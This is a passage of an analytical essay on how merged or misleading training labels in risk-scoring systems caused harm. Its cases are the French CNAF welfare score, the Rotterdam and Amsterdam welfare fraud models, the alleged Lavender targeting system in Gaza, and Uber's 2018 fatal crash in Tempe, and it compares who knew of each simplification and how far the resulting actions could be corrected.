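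The two sides also disagree about how personal characteristics may be used. CNAF defends its variables as facts it needs anyway to calculate what a household is owed. The claimants answer that using family circumstances to calculate a benefit harms nobody, but that using them to choose whom to investigate does cause harm.

The claimants expected a hearing in the spring of 2026, but searches up to early December 2026 found no judgment. A future judgment may not settle whether the tool was ever honestly described, because the court can rule on discrimination without deciding whether the agency was looking for fraud or errors.

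The public record is also incomplete for the version that was in use when the dispute began. La Quadrature du Net has published the code of the versions used from 2010 to 2018, and CNAF released the 2026 version in January of that year, but the version in between was still secret when the claimants filed their observations in February. Its target is documented, but its variables and their weights are not.

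### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam used a risk score from 2017 to 2021 to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate again. This account is based on *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), for which Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* obtained the city's model and the data behind it.

In Rotterdam, the label was "yes fraud" or "no fraud". In practice, "yes fraud" covered a wide range of changes that recipients had failed to report, whether they had hidden them or misunderstood the rules. Unlike the French target, which has a neutral name, the Rotterdam label implied that all these recipients had committed fraud, so anyone who read the output literally would believe that the system had learned to recognise fraudsters.

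The labels made matters worse. They came from past investigations, and investigators had picked many of those cases because something looked wrong. As a result, about half of the training files were labeled "yes fraud", compared with about 21% in a random sample of the city's recipients.

If this selection changed only the proportion of "yes fraud" files, we can calculate its effect on a score. The odds of fraud were 1 to 1 in the training data and 21 to 79 in the random sample, so a file that the model rates at 50% has a real chance of fraud of 21%, and one rated at 70% has a real chance of about 38%. The order of the list would stay the same. But investigators don't choose cases in a way that changes only this proportion, and if they had looked harder at some neighbourhoods or kinds of household, the order would be wrong as well.

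The 21% is the share of randomly chosen recipients with a label that includes honest mistakes as well as fraud, so even this figure is not a fraud rate. A councillor who quoted it as proof that one claimant in five cheats would again be counting honest mistakes as fraud.

The Rotterdam Court of Audit criticised the system in 2021, and the city stopped using it that year.

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model that assessed new welfare applications using 15 characteristics and the results of about 3,400 earlier investigations. Guo, Geiger and Braun describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), written for *MIT Technology Review* with access to the city's staff and documents. The label was "investigation-worthy", which describes the office's next step rather than the applicant's honesty. A caseworker still had to look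 at the file before the office could decide anything against an applicant.

The model performed poorly even with an accurate label. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals. The team reweighted the training data, which reduced the gap in tests, and in 2023 ran a three-month pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications. In the pilot, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also sent more people for investigation than the caseworkers' usual method did, but was no better at identifying those who warranted it. The city ended the project.

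Describing someone as "investigation-worthy" avoids calling them a fraud, but the description still depends on where investigators have chosen to look, as does the "investigated before" field in the invented benefits office.

### Lavender and the duty to distinguish

In war, whether someone is a civilian or a combatant can decide whether it is lawful to kill them. Article 48 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish between civilians and combatants at all times, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. If it is unclear whether a person is a civilian, they count as one. Israel has not joined the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the principle of distinction as customary law, which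 binds every state.

Fighters are harder to distinguish from civilians in armed groups, because members may not wear uniforms and may do other jobs. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) counts as fighters only those members whose continuous function is combat. Some governments and military lawyers find this too narrow and would include everyone in the group's armed wing. On either view, working for a Hamas-run public service doesn't make someone a fighter. Hamas governed Gaza, so its payroll included police officers, clerks and rescue workers. The Protocol gives civil defence workers, who dig people out of rubble and put out fires, specific protection in addition to what they have as civilians.

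In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system that rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and said it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. One source, who had worked with the army's data scientists, said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had applied it to civil defence workers in the training data.

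If that is true, the damage goes beyond the workers in the dataset, because a model trained on their communication patterns would learn to give high ratings to other people who behave like rescue workers. An attack may be lawful against one of the groups that such a label covers but is forbidden against the other, so the label alone can never justify an attack.

The officers said that when they checked the system's output, they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, which does not distinguish a fighter from a male rescue worker. They also said that the army had approved the system after checking several hundred names by hand and finding it about 90% accurate at identifying *affiliation with Hamas*. Taken at face value, a 10% error rate would mean 3,700 mistakes among 37,000 people. But the army might have counted a rescue worker on the Hamas government's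 payroll as a correct answer, in which case the number of civilians on the list could be higher.

These are all allegations. The army denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. This contradicts the officers' accounts of what the software did and how people used it. No outsider has seen the training data, so the only evidence for the claim about civil defence workers is one person's testimony.

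Human Rights Watch concluded in *Questions and Answers: Israeli Military's Use of Digital Tools in Gaza* (2024) that relying on such ratings could break the rules on distinction and on precautions in attack, partly because a suspicion score fits badly with the presumption that people are civilians. No treaty bans software that helps to choose targets, so the legality of a strike depends on what the people who ordered it knew and checked. A merged training label can mislead those people, because an officer who believes that "operative" means "fighter" will think he has checked more than he has.

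### Uber's fatal crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. This is the best documented of the cases, because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had the car's data and Uber's cooperation. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs a timeline of what the software did, in fractions of a second.

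The system sorted detected objects into classes such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian and "other", and the class affected the path it predicted for each object. It treated a vehicle as likely to continue along its lane, while an object classed as "other" had no assigned goal and might be treated as standing still. The design accounted for pedestrians crossing at crosswalks but not for people crossing elsewhere, as Herzberg was, about 110 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

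| Seconds before impact | Class | Expected path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
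| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classed the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. It also discarded an object's earlier movements whenever it changed the object's class, so after each change it treated her as something that had just appeared, although she had been walking steadily across the road. If it had kept those movements, a wrong label might not have mattered much, because anything moving sideways at walking pace towards the car's lane is a reason to brake.

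The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then took no action for another second. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms were making the car brake unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to confirm the hazard, or the human operator time to take over. Hard braking can stop a car travelling at 44 miles an hour in under three seconds, so the car still had time to stop at the first detection, but not by the time the system recognised the danger.

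The merge was one of several causes. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, its weak supervision of operators, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did also contributed. But a car must avoid hitting people wherever they are walking, and a design that expects them only at crosswalks leaves out cases that any driver would expect.

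### Who knew, and what the action did

In all of these cases, somebody close to the system knew about the simplification or could easily have known. The cases differed in whether the people who acted on the output learned of it.

| System | Who knew | What followed from the output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAF | Statisticians from the start, the public in detail from 2026 | A check, which some inspectors treated as a fraud enquiry | Target documented, inspectors' attitude reported, wrongful findings of fraud alleged |
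| Rotterdam | City staff with access to the label definitions | A new investigation | Reported from the city's files |
| Amsterdam | The team, the council and outside advisers | A caseworker's review, during a pilot | Reported, with the city's cooperation |
| Lavender | One data scientist's colleague, by his own account | Possible selection for attack | Alleged, and denied by the army |
| Uber | The engineers who designed the software | No braking until too late | Documented by the NTSB |

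Knowing what a system's outputs meant did not by itself protect anyone. CNAF's statisticians knew that they were predicting overpayments, but this made no difference to inspectors, who had only a ranked list and a fraud target. Uber's engineers knew what their classes meant, but nobody had systematically asked them what would happen to a person who fitted none of the classes. Amsterdam came closest to getting this knowledge to the people who needed it. Its label specified what the caseworker should do, and a council of welfare clients had the chance to object before the pilot and did so.

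The difference in harm depends mostly on what happens after the output. A French claimant whom the score picks out by mistake may face a humiliating visit and a ruinous demand for repayment, but she can produce her payslips and has time to dispute the finding. In Tempe, only the operator could still intervene, and the operator had a second to react and wasn't looking. A strike on a wrongly chosen target can't be undone by an appeal. The less time there is to correct an action, the earlier the system has to make the distinction, and the less an institution can rely on someone to restore it afterwards.

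Accounts of Lavender conflict on the step that matters, which is how analysts reviewed each target. If they examined each person independently, with evidence of what that person did for Hamas, they could have recognized rescue workers among the targets, whatever the training label said. If they took 20 seconds to confirm that the target was male, they could not have. The army's records of individual targeting decisions would show which account is correct.
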